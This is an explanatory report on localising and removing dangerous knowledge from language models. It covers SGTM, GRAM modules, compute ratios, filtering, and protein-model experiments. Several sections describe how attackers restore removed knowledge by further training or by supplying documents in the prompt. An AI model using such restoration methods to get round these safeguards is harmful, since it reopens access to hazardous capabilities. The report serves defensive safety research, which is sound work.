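| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | All | Reserved weights only |
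| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues' original version blocks the training signal as it passes back through the network's activations, which also disturbs the updates to other weights. SGTM computes all the updates normally and then discards those that would change the wrong weights. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, SGTM removed more of the unwanted knowledge and did less damage to the rest.

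In practice, little dangerous knowledge reached the general weights, even though every weight is trained on unlabelled text and some of that text will be dangerous. This is due to what researchers call absorption. Once the labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at a subject, similar text mostly changes those weights, even when it has no label.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much information leaks from unlabelled text into the weights that are kept. They trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the information in the unlabelled Spanish text had leaked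 into the remaining weights. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest model in this test had 64 million weights.

The researchers also trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. A narrow filter dropped only articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter, and it kept more knowledge of the other three subjects than the strict filter did. It needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

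SGTM also resisted relearning well. A model trained with SGTM needed 350 steps of further training to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model, the same number as one trained with the strict filter. The narrow filter raised the number to 325 steps, but RMU, applied after training, raised it to only 50.

### Which weights learn from which text in GRAM

SGTM produces two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer who wants to give virology to a vaccine laboratory and cybersecurity to a bank needs more combinations. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. They add several small networks, called modules, to the feed-forward network in each layer, one for each dangerous subject. The output of the layer is

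$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the main feed-forward network and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core weights, which include the main network and everything else outside the modules, are always on.

When the model trains on virology text, the core weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training updates the module on every batch of this text but updates the core weights on only some batches, half of them in Roland and colleagues' main experiment. The modules for other subjects take no part.

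Training on general text always updates the core weights. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen module was also switched on and updated for a fifth of the general batches. This trains the core weights to work with or without the modules. Without this step, general performance drops when a module is on, but switching one on for every general batch makes the core weights depend on the modules.

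The core weights therefore learn some virology, and the developer can choose how much. Freezing them during more of the training on virology text separates the subject more cleanly, but gives the general model less to learn from.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express all their results as compute ratios, which compare a model with a baseline that trained on everything. Let $L(s)$ be the baseline's loss on a subject after $s$ training steps, taken from a smooth curve fitted to its progress. If another model has a loss of $\ell$ on that subject and the finished baseline has a loss of $\ell_{\text{base}}$, the ratio is

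$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $L^{-1}$ gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. Suppose the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology text was 2.5 at step 60,000. If a model without the virology module also has a loss of 2.5 on that text, its compute ratio is 0.6, because it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

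A model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of English and general science, so even perfect removal leaves the ratio above zero. The target is therefore the ratio of a model trained on filtered data, as the first experiment shows. Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories sorted by topic and treated four topics, including alien encounters, as removable. The last column gives the ratio after brief further training on the removed topics. MaxEnt represents post-training unlearning.

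| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly, while MaxEnt lost nearly all of its effect after further training. In the same small models, separating the special topics more cleanly also made performance worse on the topics that were kept. When the core weights learned from no text on the special topics, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When they learned from all of that text, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

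### Four subjects in one model

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and more realistic data. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The four removable subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised software. Roland and colleagues tested five configurations, one with all four modules off and four with a single module on. Filtering required a separate model for each configuration, and therefore five times as much training.

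GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on the subjects it removed. The researchers then simulated an attacker trying to restore the removed knowledge with about half a million tokens on each subject. GRAM and filtering resisted about equally well, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect, as it had with the stories. The attack was modest, using little more than 1% of the baseline's training text on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computation could partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

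A simpler method did just as well in this test. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on each dangerous subject. But turning on all four adapters at once made the model worse at everything, whereas GRAM with all four modules on was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. Four GRAM modules can therefore give 16 usable combinations from one training run.

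Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training data for the larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at nearly every size, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers think the ratio fell because a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning ordinary language, while a large baseline also learns details it can get only from specialist text. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. GRAM's result for the kept subject at 5 billion weights was unusually high, which they attribute to a change in how they combined training batches.

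This trend is less reassuring than it looks. The compute ratio measures how far a model falls behind a baseline of the same size, and larger baselines are much better. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the larger models still predicted the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did. An attacker will care about how much the model knows, not how far it falls behind a baseline that the developer never released. The larger models also resisted relearning more partly because the attacker's half a million tokens were a smaller share of their training data.

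### When half the labels are missing

In a separate test on models with 400 million weights, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so those models learned any virology in it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it.

With all the modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the dangerous subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 0.96, slightly below their 0.99. Absorption probably explains GRAM's advantage on the dangerous subjects, as it does for SGTM. To get this result, the researchers had to use much smaller modules than in the main experiment, so a developer couldn't simply reuse the same settings.

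This is the strongest argument for localisation over filtering, because no developer can label every document correctly. But the missing labels in the test were spread evenly over the data. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous procedure described in everyday language, and the right module may be least likely to absorb these. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the open questions.

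### The distance from a working product

All the GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction usually improves along with performance on tasks, but these experiments didn't test whether a GRAM model without its virology module could help someone plan an experiment. Instruction training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, could strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model, but its effect is also unknown.

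Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The dual-use argument applies to both GRAM and filtering.

For an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete the dangerous modules before publishing. A switch that the user controls protects nothing.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even if a developer removes a subject perfectly, users can still paste a paper on it into the prompt, and a model with a search tool can find the paper on its own. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing knowledge from a model doesn't prevent this, and Shilov and colleagues, who cite it, expect the same of SGTM.

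*Deep Ignorance* measured the problem with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

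The researchers point out that a person who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is true if the document states the answer directly, but less true if the reader needs help understanding the document or adapting it to other equipment.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a database that only approved users can search. The model would then have access to the knowledge only when serving those users.

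### Working out what was left out

A model that reasons well might reconstruct missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. The experiments on filtering and localisation provide little evidence about this risk. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no chat training and answered single questions, and Roland and colleagues measured only prediction. A filter that keeps a fact from these models may not keep it from a much stronger model that can spend hours on the problem. Roger's argument implies that a filter should stay effective for longer in virology than for types of software flaw.

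Protein models provide limited evidence of how much a model can learn about an excluded subject from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered this correlation by 0.124 on average for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins. The drop was large for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and close to zero for the family that includes influenza.

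They then gave a filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between its scores on viruses and the unfiltered model's original scores, and 33% on a second set of tests. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filter still made a difference, but part of what it had removed could be recovered from data it allowed.

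### Training the knowledge back in

An attacker who has the missing data can undo the filtering more directly, by training the model on it. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had left out, the models regained almost all of their performance on viruses. Restoring the 3-billion-weight model's ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models.

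Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 on some of the viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and this improved some of its dangerous capabilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knows how much of the lost capability this restored.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results offer some support for controlling data. When they removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the damage stayed mostly within those groups, and the models did not readily compensate by learning from other viruses. Restricting access to unpublished sequences could therefore help, but most of the relevant protein data is already public.
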